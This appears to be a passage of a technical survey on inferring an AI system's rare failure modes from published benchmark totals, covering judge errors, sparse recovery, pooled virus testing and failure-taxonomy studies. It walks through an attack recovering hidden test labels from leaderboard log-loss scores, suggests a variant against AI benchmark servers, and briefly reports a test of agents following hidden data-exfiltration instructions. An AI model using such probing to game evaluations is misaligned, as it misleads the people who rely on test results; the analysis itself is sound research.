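More than half of the failures on T1 are now false. The analyst can't tell this from the table, because the false failures come from the same run and the totals still add up exactly. No list of three or four modes fits the table any more, but fifteen lists of five do, and each includes at least one mode in L3, where the system never failed.

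If the analyst knows the judge's false-positive rate f and the fraction m of real failures that it misses, it is possible to correct each total. For a slice with n prompts,

real failures ≈ (published failures − fn) / (1 − f − m).

For T1, with n = 3,333, f = 0.01 and m = 0, this gives (54 − 33.3)/0.99, or about 21. But the number of false failures varies by chance, with a standard error of about six on T1. The rate f is also uncertain. If people recheck 1,000 good answers and find that the judge flagged ten, the estimate of 1% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, or ten failures on T1. Reducing that error to five failures would require rechecking about 4,400 good answers.

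The correction also requires the judge to be equally reliable for all kinds of answers. If the judge wrongly marks answers as failures more often in one language, the extra failures look like a real weakness of the system in that language. The analyst then needs to measure the judge's error rate separately on answers in that language.

### Different setups and incomplete tables

For AI agents, combining totals from several reports because no single one has them all can introduce errors much larger than any rare mode. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports Epoch AI's measurements on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs for a model to fix. Changing only the *scaffold*, the software that controls the agent and gives it tools, moved the score by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. By comparison, the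 standard error for a score of around 65% on 500 problems is about two points, and the mode (L1,T1) in the running example accounts for 0.21 points.

Scores on simpler tests vary too. The same model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, depending on the settings. The hosting provider can matter even more. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through some providers and below 40% through others. The Decoder attributes such differences to problems such as truncated or empty answers and incorrectly transmitted settings. An empty answer counts as a failure, but it isn't evidence that the model is weak in a language or task.

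An analyst can catch some of these problems by comparing overall failure rates. If one report breaks the failures down by language and another by task, both sets of totals should give the same overall rate, apart from sampling error. If the rates differ greatly, the analyst should not combine the totals. Matching rates do not prove that the reports are compatible, since two setups can have equal overall rates and fail on different prompts. Rescaling one set of totals to match the other does not make them compatible either, because it assumes that the change of setup affected every failure mode by the same factor.

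Missing results can also make totals incompatible. When OpenAI evaluated o3 and o4-mini on SWE-bench, it could run only 477 of the 500 problems, omitting 4.6% of the test. If the missing problems are harder or easier than the rest, an average over the remaining ones is biased. A breakdown that includes the missing problems also covers a different set from that average, so the two may not agree.

Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated this effect on rankings. Each simulated system has an ability θ, and each test item has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the item separates strong systems from weak ones. The probability of success is

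1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

With a = 1, a strong system (θ = 2) tested on hard items (b = 1) and a weak system (θ = −0.5) tested on easy items (b = −1.5) have the same average success rate, about 73%, even though the first system is far better.

Kang ranked the systems by their average scores and compared the result with their true order using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In a simulated test of eight security products against six types of attack, with a third of the combinations missing, the correlation was 0.809. In that example, a weak product faced only easy attacks and a strong one faced mostly hard ones, so it shows a possible result more than a typical one. A broader set of simulations varied the proportion of missing results from 0% to 70% and the range of difficulty from 0.5 to 5. The lowest correlation was 0.24 when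 the missing results depended on difficulty and 0.77 when they were missing at random.

*Item response theory*, which estimates ability and difficulty together, kept the correlation at 0.993 or higher. Kang acknowledges that the simulated data came from the model the method assumes, which favours the method. The study also tests rankings rather than the recovery of failure modes. A model with a single ability per system cannot represent a system that is strong in general but fails at one task in one language, so even a correct ranking would not reveal that failure.

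### How much misfit to allow

Once the totals contain errors, the analyst has to replace y = Ax with a condition that allows some misfit. The noise-tolerant ℓ0 problem is to

minimize the number of nonzero entries of x, subject to ‖Ax − y‖ ≤ ε and x ≥ 0,

where ‖Ax − y‖ is the square root of the sum of squared misfits and ε is the tolerance. The ℓ1 version minimizes the sum of the entries instead. Bertsimas and colleagues use a related form that fixes the number of modes at no more than k and minimizes the misfit. It also accepts extra linear constraints, such as a known overall failure rate.

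*Computational Complexity versus Statistical Performance on Sparse Recovery Problems* (Roulet, Boumal and d'Aspremont, 2015) gives a guarantee for the ℓ1 version. If ε is at least as large as the true noise, the distance between the ℓ1 answer and the true list is at most 2ε/σ. Here σ is the smallest value of ‖Az‖ among length-1 changes z to the true list whose direction does not raise its sum of absolute values. The bound holds because both lists fit the data to within ε, so their totals differ by at most 2ε, and each unit of distance between the lists changes the totals by at least σ.

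For attribute totals, swaps often make σ zero, and the bound then gives no information, however small the noise. The tolerance also biases the ℓ1 version, which returns the lowest overall failure rate the tolerance allows. Fixing the sum at the published rate removes this bias, but all the lists that fit then tie again.

The right tolerance depends on the source of the error. For rounding, the analyst should allow each total to be off by up to half a unit in its last printed digit. For totals from independent runs, the analyst can divide each misfit by its standard error and limit the sum of the squares. In the example with three separate runs and 35 totals, that sum averages 35 for the true list and stays below about 50 in 95% of cases. For a judge's false positives, the analyst should correct the totals and then add the uncertainty of the correction to the totals' standard errors.

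A tolerance that is too small makes the search add modes that explain only noise, while one that is too large hides rare modes. By the earlier calculation, leaving out a mode with f failures raises the expected sum of squares by at most (0.26f)², which is 7 for ten failures and 28 for twenty. With a limit of 50, a search for the shortest list will usually drop the mode with ten failures, since this raises the expected sum from 35 to at most 42. It can drop the mode with twenty only if other modes account for part of the misfit.

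Standard errors don't account for a change of scaffold. If the analyst suspects that one or two totals come from a different setup, minimizing the sum of absolute misfits is safer than minimizing the sum of squares, because a single bad total then has less influence. In simulations with occasional large errors, Bertsimas and colleagues found that the ℓ0 method with absolute misfits gave shorter and more accurate lists than the corresponding ℓ1 method, and better lists than ℓ0 with squared misfits. If an entire breakdown comes from another setup, most of its totals may be wrong, so the analyst should leave it out.

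## Experiments that recover rare items from pooled or total results

No published study appears to have identified a real AI system's failure modes from its published totals, so the experiments below are indirect evidence. They identify voters' rankings, hidden test labels, infected patients and influential words. The results were best where the experimenters chose which items to combine in each measurement.

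A lack of totals doesn't explain the gap. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, counted 363 entries that give scores for subsets of their task, such as levels of difficulty, and 91 that do not.

The nearest studies either use totals for another purpose or look for failure patterns with richer data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models average benchmark scores because question-level results are often unavailable. It represents each system's performance on the roughly 16,000 questions of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, as a single number and does not try to locate failures within them. *ProbeLLM* (2026) searches for groups of related failures, but it does so by sending the system new questions.

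In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) check proposed error patterns against the result for every example. Their procedure, JANUS, shuffles the labels that define a group to see how large a difference chance alone can produce, then tests the real pattern on held-out examples. Even with per-example results, JANUS rarely confirmed a pattern when the error rates differed by 5 to 15 percentage points. Differences of that size should be harder to confirm from totals alone.

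### Ballots and sushi: totals that nobody designed

In an election for president of the American Psychological Association, 5,738 voters ranked all five candidates. Farias and colleagues reduced these ballots to 25 totals, each the percentage of voters who put a particular candidate in a particular place, and looked for a short list of rankings that would reproduce those totals. In an earlier version of the paper, they call such totals "a given as opposed to being a design choice".

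Farias and colleagues treat the real ballots as spread over all 120 possible rankings. They could not prove any guarantee for their greedy search, but it found six rankings with weights from 6% to 21%. The totals computed from these six differ from the true totals by less than 7.5% on average. An exact fit could have needed up to 17 rankings.

This compresses the totals well, but it doesn't show which rankings the voters chose. Each of the 25 totals lies between 14% and 28%, which leaves many ways to swap some rankings for others without changing the totals. For each of the 120 rankings, some distribution that omits it fits all the totals, so the totals alone cannot prove that anyone cast that ranking.

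Farias and colleagues report more success with a question about the whole electorate. They applied the Hare system to their six rankings. This system repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those votes to the remaining candidates. Candidate 1 won, as in the count of all the ballots, and the full order (1, 3, 2, 4, 5) agreed with an earlier analysis of more detailed totals.

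That agreement appears to depend on a misreading of the notation. The paper writes each ranking as a five-digit number and explains 24153 as candidate 2 first, candidate 4 second, and so on. Read this way, the six rankings give candidate 2 about 27% of first places, while the ballots gave 14%. The rankings reproduce the totals with the reported accuracy only if the first digit is candidate 1's place, the second is candidate 2's place, and so on.

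Under the reading that fits, the Hare system eliminates candidates 2, 1, 3 and 4 in that order, and candidate 5 wins. Candidate 1 trailed candidate 5 by half a percentage point in the second round and would otherwise have won. Several fitted totals are off by more than that, so the sparse list is too rough to determine the winner.

The second dataset contains 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. From 100 totals, the same search produced 18 rankings out of 3.6 million possible, with an average relative error of 10.2%. The small revenue losses mentioned earlier came from these rankings. Neither experiment had a sparse set of true rankings to recover, so neither could show how many rankings the method identifies correctly or at what K it starts to fail. Both do confirm that a short list of rankings can fit real totals well even when the population is not sparse.

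### Test labels behind a leaderboard score

A leaderboard score is also a total, but a contestant can influence what goes into it. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, used this to recover all the hidden labels of a test set without training a classifier. The competition, on the website Kaggle, asked contestants to sort 512 cervical scans into three classes. Contestants submitted a probability for each class of each image and received the *log-loss*,

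log-loss = −(1/n) × the sum, over all n images, of log(probability given to the true class).

Whitehill illustrates the attack with two images. The contestant gives the first image probabilities of e⁻² and e⁻¹ for classes 1 and 2, gives the second e⁻⁸ and e⁻⁴, and assigns each image's remaining probability to class 3. If the reported loss is 3, the first image must belong to class 1 and the second to class 2, because (2 + 4)/2 = 3 and the other eight combinations all give different losses.

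The full attack repeats this in batches:

1. For images whose labels are already known, submit the correct class.
2. For the next few images, submit specially chosen probabilities.
3. For all the others, give each class a probability of one third, which adds a known constant to the loss.
4. Subtract the known parts and try every labelling of the batch until one matches.

After a few smaller batches, Whitehill probed six images at a time, giving 3⁶ = 729 possible labellings per batch. He had all 512 labels correct after 98 rounds, well within the limit of five submissions a day. The perfect score put him fourth of 848 on the first-stage leaderboard. He fell to 225th when the organizers scored everyone on a larger set that included images he had not probed.

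This attack works because the contestant gives the possible labels unequal weights, so different labellings produce different scores. It does not depend on sparsity. If the contestant instead assigned a probability of 80% to one class of every image and 10% to each of the others, the score would show only how many guesses were right. A failure total likewise gives only a count, because every failed prompt adds the same amount.

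Even arbitrary weights did not always work. In one random design for four images, two different labellings gave losses of 1.18479 and 1.18488, too close to distinguish in a rounded score. Whitehill tried about 10,000 random designs to find one for six images in which all the losses were at least 0.0015 apart. For seven images, he never found a design whose smallest gap between losses was above 0.0001. His theoretical upper limit on that gap is about 0.016, so a better search might still have succeeded.

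Rounding the score did much more harm. Whitehill simulated a leaderboard that scored a fixed but unknown subset of 512 out of 2,048 images. Whitehill probed four images at a time and varied the number of decimal places in the score. Random guessing would get a third of the labels right.

| Decimal places in the score | Labels recovered correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% |
| 2 | 47.8% |
| 3 | 59.4% |
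| 4 | 78.7% |
| 5 | 93.6% |

An outsider could apply a milder version to an AI benchmark that publishes its prompts but keeps the correct answers private on a scoring server. The outsider would submit the system's real answers for a chosen group of prompts and blanks for the rest. If blanks count as wrong, the outsider can calculate the number of failures in that group from the score. Benchmark operators may limit submissions or forbid the practice.

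### Pooled virus tests

A pooled virus test is the closest physical counterpart to y = Ax with x ≥ 0. P-BEST, a method that Israeli laboratories used for COVID-19, puts part of each patient's sample into several pools and tests only the pools. Each reading reflects the sum of the viral loads in the pool, and most patients have a load of zero. *High capacity clinical SARS-CoV-2 molecular testing using combinatorial pooling* (Zismanov, Shalem and colleagues, 2024) describes P-BEST's validation and clinical use.

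The decoder searches for the smallest set of infected samples that makes the readings most likely under a model of measurement errors, which is a noise-tolerant form of the ℓ0 search. It then reports a sample as positive only if all its pools are strongly positive and at least one of them contains no other possibly infected sample. The second requirement is the unique-witness condition applied to the decoder's list of possibly infected samples. The laboratory individually retests any sample on that list that fails either requirement.

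The pools follow pseudo-random designs, each with a maximum recommended proportion of infected samples. The last two columns of the table, calculated from these maximums, show that the number of pools is always about three times K log(N/K), the quantity that governs recovery from random measurements.

| Samples, N | Pools, M | Highest recommended proportion infected | Infected samples at that proportion, K | M ÷ (K log(N/K)) |
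|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 1% | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| 96 | 25 | 2% | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 384 | 94 | 2% | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| 282 | 94 | 4% | 11.3 | 2.6 |
| 96 | 46 | 6% | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| 188 | 94 | 6% | 11.3 | 3.0 |
| 372 | 186 | 6% | 22.3 | 3.0 |
| 282 | 188 | 10% | 28.2 | 2.9 |

To validate P-BEST, the laboratories tested 3,636 samples both individually and in pools. Each of the 35 experiments included at least as many infected samples as its design was meant to handle. Of the 141 samples with a clearly detectable infection, P-BEST reported 97 as positive, flagged 43 for retesting and missed one. Of the 3,482 uninfected samples, it reported none as positive and flagged 99 for retesting. Of the 13 samples with very little virus, it flagged eight for retesting and reported five as negative.

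Recovery failed in the cases we would expect from the theory. Of the 43 infected samples that needed retesting, 21 shared every pool with other infected samples, which Zismanov and colleagues call overcrowding. The other 22 had a pool with a weak or invalid reading. The witness rule called for more data in these cases, whereas a plain search for the smallest set might have returned a wrong answer.

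The laboratories later used P-BEST on 837,138 patient samples with 270,095 tests, about a third as many as individual testing would have needed. *Use of compressed sensing to expedite high-throughput diagnostic testing for COVID-19* (Waldstein, Yi and colleagues, 2022) describes another pooling design, intended for use when up to 14.3% of samples are infected. But the pooling depends on most samples containing no virus at all. AI failures may not meet a similar condition, because a language model may fail occasionally on almost any input.

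### Masked prompts and training data

Designed measurements also work on language models when the analyst can run the model repeatedly. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) masks parts of a single input, records how the output changes, and uses the results to decode which combinations of words or sentences influence the output.

SPEX writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each subset of the n words. A term's sign depends on whether an odd or even number of its words remain unmasked. There are 2ⁿ terms, and the method assumes that only a few are large. Recovery then takes three steps:

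1. Choose the masks so that the results divide all the terms into 256 random groups and give the total of each group. Do this with three independent groupings.
2. Repeat the runs with shifted masks, which reverse the signs of some terms. In a group with one large term, the pattern of signs identifies that term, and an error-correcting code protects the pattern against noise.
3. Subtract every term found from the other totals that include it, and look for more groups with a single large term.

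Such a group is also a unique witness, which the design creates on purpose. For 1,000 words, the paper's formula gives about 38,000 model runs. An ℓ1 method would first have to list its candidates, which are the more than 8 × 10¹² combinations of up to five words.

ℓ1 is competitive when the list of terms is short enough to write out. Kang and colleagues note that a Lasso on the same terms typically predicts the output better than other regression-based methods, and suggest that a refined version of SPEX should sometimes use it. With designed masks, then, the main disadvantage of ℓ1 is the length of the list, not the ties it produces with one-way failure totals.

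The experiments covered 160 film reviews and 200 question-answering examples. For long inputs, SPEX predicted the output under new random masks up to 20% better than methods that score each word separately. In one example with 128 sentences, it identified the three that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. The truly influential combinations are unknown in most of these tests, so there is no error rate to compare with P-BEST's.

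One case study comes close to diagnosing an AI failure. GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time to a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the people on the track. Kang and colleagues used SPEX to trace the error to a combination of four words: both occurrences of "trolley", plus "pulling" and "lever". They suggest that the model had overfitted to the familiar puzzle. To find the combination, they needed many runs of a single prompt with different words masked, and no published failure rate contains comparable information.

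SPEX can fail when the important combinations are not sparse. The older sparse-transform algorithm it builds on failed on every problem in the study until the researchers modified it. SPEX may also require too many runs for expensive models, and a successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), is designed to reduce that number.

*STRIDE* (2026) applies the ℓ1 method to a different problem, finding which training examples influenced a model's prediction. It measures the effect of overlapping subsets of the training data and solves for the effect of each example. Each example appears in exactly d subsets. Exact recovery of any k influential examples requires that every group of s ≤ 2k examples be spread across at least (1 − ε)ds different subsets, with ε below 1/6, so the examples in a group must share very few subsets.

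Attribute totals do not meet this condition. In the catalogue of ten attributes with four values each, every failure mode also counts towards ten one-way totals. For k = 2, any four modes would have to cover at least 34 different totals between them, but the four modes of a swap between two attributes cover only 12.

*STRIDE* reports that its Lasso found very sparse solutions at every scale, and calls this consistent with successful recovery. Sparsity alone is weak evidence of recovery, since the election ballots also have a sparse fit.

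### How much the groupings contribute

| Experiment | Unknowns | Measurements | Groupings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farias and colleagues, election | 120 rankings | 25 totals | Given | Six rankings fit the totals; the ballots were not sparse |
| Farias and colleagues, sushi | 3.6 million rankings | 100 totals | Given | 18 rankings fit the totals; the survey was not sparse |
| Whitehill, competition | 512 labels | 98 rounds of scores | Chosen | Every label correct |
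| Zismanov and colleagues, validation | 3,636 samples | 1,351 pools | Chosen | 97 of 141 clear infections reported, 43 retested, one missed |
| Kang and colleagues | Combinations of up to about 1,000 words | About 38,000 runs at 1,000 words | Chosen | Better predictions; true list mostly unknown |

The experiments with chosen groupings clearly did better at identifying individual items, but they had other advantages. Few of the virus samples were positive, and the laboratory could retest doubtful ones. Whitehill knew that each label had one of three values. The true election data were not sparse, and there was no second round of measurements, so better groupings alone might not have been enough. No experiment here applies both kinds of grouping to the same sparse data, so the effect of grouping can't be measured separately.

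In the running example, suppose the testers publish the seven totals and the combined failure share for a random slice of three of the nine modes, such as (L1,T3), (L2,T1) and (L3,T2). The share for this slice is zero, so (L1,T3) has no failures. All 0.71% in L1 must then belong to T1 and T2, whose totals are 0.21% and 0.50%. This determines every share without any assumption about sparsity, which the seven totals alone could not do. Of the 84 possible slices of three modes, 30 would determine every share.

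### Random overlapping slices in a published evaluation

The earlier evaluation, with 10 languages, 20 tasks and 5 risk categories, has 1,000 possible failure modes. If five of them occur, K log(N/K) is about 26. Judging by the virus-testing designs, the testers would probably need about three times as many measurements. In a realistic design, they could publish the failure counts of 80 random slices, each containing 100 modes, with every mode in eight slices.

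Slices with zero failures would rule out most of the absent failure modes. Five failure modes typically affect about 33 of the 80 slices. An absent mode would remain possible only if all eight of its slices were among those 33, and on average fewer than one of the 995 absent modes would meet this condition. If one did, the counts in the affected slices would usually be enough to rule it out.

The next table gives the expected number of randomly scattered failure modes without a unique witness, alongside the earlier figures for the 35 one-way totals.

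| Modes that occur, K | 35 one-way totals | 80 random slices |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 3.2 | 0.6 |

Much of this improvement comes from publishing more numbers. With only 35 random slices and each mode in three of them, the expected number of modes without a witness would be 0.14 for five modes, hardly better than 0.19. Randomness matters more when the failures are related. If all five modes involve the same language, that number rises to about 0.55 under one-way totals. It stays at 0.001 under the 80 random slices, because a shared language doesn't make two modes more likely to share a slice.

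To give outsiders this advantage, the testers would have to publish:

- the modes in each slice, or the random seed and program that generate them
- the number of prompts and the exact number of failures in each slice
- the labels that define the catalogue
- a commitment to the slices from before the run, so that nobody can choose them to hide a weakness

All the counts should come from the same run and the same scoring method. False positives remain a problem. If the test has 10,000 prompts spread evenly over the modes, each slice contains 1,000, and a judge that wrongly flags 1% of good answers adds about ten false failures to each slice. The slices then no longer have zero failures, so the analyst has to look for modes whose eight slices all have slightly high failure counts. For a mode with five failures, the combined signal is about 4.5 standard errors, compared with about 3 from the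 one-way totals.

The practical case for such slices is weaker than the case for pooled virus tests. A laboratory saves money by testing fewer pools, but an AI tester has already scored every prompt. Anyone who can calculate the random slices can also count the failures in all 1,000 combinations and publish those counts, which would be simpler for readers and need no decoder. Random slices also do not protect confidential results, because they are useful only if outsiders can recover the failure modes from them. They make most sense as a supplement when a developer is willing to publish several dozen numbers but not a table of thousands.

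## Are AI failures few and separable? Studies of recorded failures

Choosing better slices helps only if the failures fall into a few modes and the catalogue contains those modes. We cannot test either assumption from published totals, but several 2026 studies sorted individual failures into groups. Their counts range from 2 groups to 665, largely because they define a failure mode differently. Most group failures by the kind of error the system made, whereas a catalogue lists the circumstances in which the system fails.

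### A few broad categories cover most errors

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence that errors are concentrated. The researchers sampled 7,049 wrong answers from 83 models on 35 datasets, about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset. A language model compared each wrong answer with a reference answer or with other models' correct answers, identified the first major error and gave it a short label. It then sorted the labels into 17 categories, which form the ErrorAtlas taxonomy. The most common are logical reasoning errors, missing required elements and computation errors.

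The number of categories, 17, depends partly on the instructions. The default settings allowed at most 25, and the prompt forbade vague ones such as "Other". ErrorAtlas covers 95.2% of the sampled failures. The remainder includes rare categories that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues left out, which matter most in a search for rare failure modes. The sample also contains only about 85 failures per model on average, too few to reveal the rare modes of any single system.

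Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, use ErrorAtlas and similar taxonomies to argue that a system used for a fixed purpose fails in a small number of recurring ways. The taxonomies they rely on have roughly 8 to 20 categories, based on about 10,000 to 300,000 failures. They propose that the number of modes found after T failures is at most

A + σ ln T,

up to a ceiling set by the area of use. With A = 0, the taxonomies give values of σ between 0.87 and 1.85. Arbuzov and colleagues call this a postulate, because each taxonomy provides only a final count and nobody has published a curve of how the number of modes grows as failures accumulate. They also distinguish the categories that researchers choose from the underlying modes, and say that nobody has measured how closely the two agree.

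One of their examples shows how little a broad category can reveal about why a model failed. Two error types, AssertionError and NameError, account for 86.35% of the failures of 14 models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Python raises an AssertionError when a check fails. On this benchmark, that usually means the program ran but returned the wrong result, and the label doesn't indicate why.

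Even a concentrated distribution can leave many failures outside the largest categories. For planning purposes, Arbuzov and colleagues assume that the top m of 17 categories cover a fraction ln m / ln 17 of the failures, so the top three cover 39% and the top five cover 57%. Two-way totals guarantee recovery only if at most three modes account for all the failures. This condition would fail under their assumption, because 61% of the failures fall outside the top three categories.

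Kelly and colleagues' results for Humanity's First Exam look more concentrated, with 73% of the wrong answers in visual perception. But the prompts come in 136 families of four related versions, and the five best models consistently solved only 80.5% to 92.4% of the families. Each of these models therefore failed at least once in roughly 10 to 27 families, which is the range of K if we treat every family as a candidate failure mode.

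### Specific causes number in the hundreds

In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) obtained a very different result for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. They ran 22 combinations of model and scaffold in 347 test environments, built from 14 tasks in ten benchmarks, and collected 1,244 failures. For each failure, a language model described what the agent did wrong or omitted, when it happened, what condition triggered it and what the agent should have done.

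The program then linked failures with similar descriptions and checked that each group was distinct. The average similarity within a group had to exceed the highest similarity between any member and any outside failure by a fixed margin. With a margin of 0.02, there were 565 groups:

- 361 with a single failure
- 177 with several failures from the same combination of model and scaffold
- 27 with failures from more than one combination

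The largest group had 15 failures. For comparison, the formula from Arbuzov and colleagues, with σ = 1.85 and A = 0, allows about 13 modes for 1,244 failures. They had not tested the formula on agents and had warned that the number of modes might grow faster there.

Pooling 22 agents produces more modes than one system would show, but the individual agents also failed in many ways. With the same scaffold, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 132 failures in 68 groups, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 143 in 52. These counts do not show how often each cause would occur in an ordinary evaluation. The search favoured neglected types of task, which increases variety, but it also created new tasks designed to repeat errors it had already found.

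Cataloguing failures assumes that each one follows from a combination of circumstances, but those repeat tests raise doubts about whether every failure has such a stable cause. Each new task kept the suspected trigger and changed details such as the subject, data or output format. Huang and colleagues tested 94 explanations on at least three such tasks each. The error never recurred for 48 of them, recurred on at least two-thirds of the tasks for 20, and recurred less often for the other 26.

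Huang and colleagues also tested the method without requiring groups to be distinct. On 961 of the failures, with a margin of 0.05, the full method produced 505 groups, 11 of which included more than one agent configuration. Without the requirement, chains of similar failures merged into 23 groups, one of which contained 650 failures.

To compare the two versions, they set aside a quarter of the failures and had a language model match them to the group descriptions. The same model then compared each matched failure with one from the chosen group, and this confirmed 91.8% of the matches for the full method and 78.0% for the looser one. In a repeat evaluation, the figures were 91.4% and 70.7%. These percentages may be too high, because one model did both steps and failures it matched to no group did not count. The difference between the methods still suggests that the 23 groups mixed unrelated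 errors.

The correct number may not be 505. On the full set of failures, a margin of 0.05 gave 659 groups with 89.3% agreement, and a margin of 0.02 gave 565 with 88.5%. Human annotators accepted 90% of the descriptions the method assigned but failed to reject about 17% of similar descriptions from other groups, so neighbouring groups may overlap.

### Grouping tasks by which models fail

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks mainly by which models pass and fail them. It starts with 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks and results from 18 models, keeps the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models failed, and sorts those into 25 groups. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) gives a small example of such a group, seven questions that GPT models consistently get wrong and most other models get right.

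This approach requires results from many models, because in a single system's results all failed tasks have the same pattern and would form one group. The approach can suggest candidate failure modes for a catalogue, but it cannot determine how many modes one system has.

The 25 groups are also not very distinct. Saban reports a silhouette score of 0.119, on a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and scores near 0 mean overlapping ones. Randomly shuffling each model's results gave negative scores, so the pattern is unlikely to be chance. But the number of groups ranged from 8 to 25, depending on how much weight the method gave to the wording of the tasks. Saban says the silhouette score guided the choice of weight, but a different weight produced a higher score of 0.28, with 14 groups. That weight left about 24% of the tasks ungrouped, compared with 3% for the chosen one.

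The data have problems too. More than half of the pass and fail entries were missing, and Saban replaced them with each model's average. All four leading models failed 836 tasks, of which 809 come from MMLU and MBPP, a set of short programming problems. If these results are right, all four failed about 91% of the MBPP tasks and 71% of the MMLU questions. Both benchmarks are fairly easy for current models, so a fault in the scoring or the prompts seems more likely than real failures. Such a fault could also explain why general-knowledge questions and programming tasks ended up in the same groups.

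Saban did find a scoring fault in another part of the study, which tested whether agents would carry out a hidden instruction to send data out of a sandbox. For one type of attack, a language-model judge reported success in 73% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. The sandbox recorded no network commands in any of those runs, because the agents had described the malicious script but not run it. These recorded failures were the judge's errors, but an analyst who had only the judge's totals would have looked for a weakness in the agents.

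### How the definition changes the number

The number of failure modes found depends on how researchers collect failures as well as how they group them. *ProbeLLM* defines a failure mode as a recurring pattern of failures with a common cause, and searches for modes by grouping descriptions of the question and the error. For each of four models, failures on existing benchmarks formed 2 to 6 groups. When the method generated new questions around earlier failures, the same models each had 10 to 19 groups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, went from 2 groups averaging 114 failures to 11 groups averaging about 14.

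Across the five models for which *ProbeLLM* reports the proportion, the clustering left 32% to 50% of failures ungrouped as noise. Among all 12 models tested, those with higher error rates tended to have more groups of failures, with a correlation of 0.864. *ProbeLLM* takes this as evidence that weaker models fail in more varied ways, but having more failures to group could produce the same correlation.

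The counts in this table come from different systems and tests, so they are not estimates of the same quantity.

| Study | What counts as one mode | Data | Modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashury-Tahan and colleagues | Similar first major error | 7,049 failures, 83 models | 17 |
| *ProbeLLM*, existing benchmarks | Similar question and error | Failures of one model at a time | 2 to 6 |
| *ProbeLLM*, new questions | Similar question and error | Failures of one model at a time | 10 to 19 |
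| Saban | Similar pattern of passes and failures across models | 1,253 tasks, 18 models | 25 |
| Huang and colleagues, no distinctness requirement | Chain of similar causes | 961 failures | 23 |
| Huang and colleagues, margin 0.05 | Similar cause, clearly distinct from other groups | 961 failures | 505 |
| Huang and colleagues, margin 0.20 | The same, with a stricter margin | 961 failures | 665 |

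Broad categories keep K small by combining failures that need different repairs. When Huang and colleagues sorted the same 961 failures into eight fixed categories, 264 fell under "incomplete", and these came from 163 of the narrower groups. One agent had planned an action without taking it, while another had done the work but stopped before saving the file. A developer who knew only that about a quarter of failures were "incomplete" would not know which of these problems to fix.

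Narrow groups do show something to fix, but most are too small to recover from totals. Because the 361 groups with a single failure are all the same size, one-way totals generally cannot rule out swaps like the earlier one between two languages and two tasks.

Defining failure modes by what repairs them might be a useful compromise. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that giving a model a Python interpreter can reduce errors in arithmetic, unit conversion, counting, list handling and dates. These five kinds of error would then count as one mode. But the analyst would have to know which repairs work before cataloguing the modes.

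The studies also differ on whether a failed prompt can belong to several modes. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues record only the first major error, so each failure counts once. Huang and colleagues record every error they identify in a failed run. Shares calculated from their groups could therefore add up to more than the overall failure rate, which would break the equation y = Ax.

### Causes cut across the reported attributes

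A benchmark's subject is often a poor guide to why a model failed. MMLU-Pro, Omni-MATH and GPQA are hard largely because they require reasoning, but Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that about 44% of errors on them had little to do with reasoning. Many of these were miscalculations, counting errors or missing parts of the answer. A high failure rate on one of these benchmarks therefore does not show that a model reasons badly.

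The causes that Huang and colleagues describe would rarely appear in a catalogue of languages, tasks and subjects. For example, some agents transferred a customer to a human and then omitted the required closing steps. Others kept researching until the run ended and never created the required JSON file. An evaluation could record which tasks require a JSON file, but someone would first have to suspect that this requirement mattered.

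If the catalogue doesn't record the attribute that failures share, one cause can look like many failure modes. An agent that forgets to save its output in legal, medical and financial tasks has one problem, but totals by subject count it as three. Causes that recur across subjects are often the most important to fix, and they are the least sparse in a catalogue organized by subject. Conversely, a single entry such as "medical tasks in Swahili" sometimes contains several unrelated errors.

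Saban reports that 86.7% of the 25 groups include tasks from two or more benchmarks. That percentage is impossible with 25 groups, since 21 would be 84% and 22 would be 88%. It matches 13 out of 15, and an earlier version of the taxonomy had 15 groups, so the figure may be left over from that version. The apparent scoring problems further weaken the figure as evidence that real weaknesses appear across benchmarks.

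A better example is a smaller test in the same study, with 363 conversations classified by eleven skills and seven levels of depth. Depth 0 is a single exchange, and higher levels are longer conversations. All five models failed one group of 162 conversations, mostly at depth 6, regardless of the skill. This weakness would show up in a breakdown by depth but not in one by skill alone. Even with both attributes, the catalogue would need a separate mode for every affected skill.

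### What the published breakdowns could determine

These studies had the item-level records, but their papers, like other evaluations, mostly report one-way breakdowns. The last column of this table applies the 2^t limit to a catalogue that combines only the listed attributes, except in the first row, where it also includes a second attribute such as question type.

| Evaluation | Published breakdown | Totals | Cross-tabulated | Largest K with guaranteed recovery |
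|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ProbeLLM*, each model | 5 benchmarks | 5 | No | 0 |
| Saban, conversations | 11 skills and 7 depths | 18 | No | 1 |
| Huang and colleagues | 22 agent configurations and 13 starting tasks | 35 | No | 1, if both breakdowns covered the same failures |

*ProbeLLM* publishes 60 error rates, five for each of its 12 models. If a model failed on only one type of question in one benchmark, its five rates would show which benchmark it was but not which type of question.

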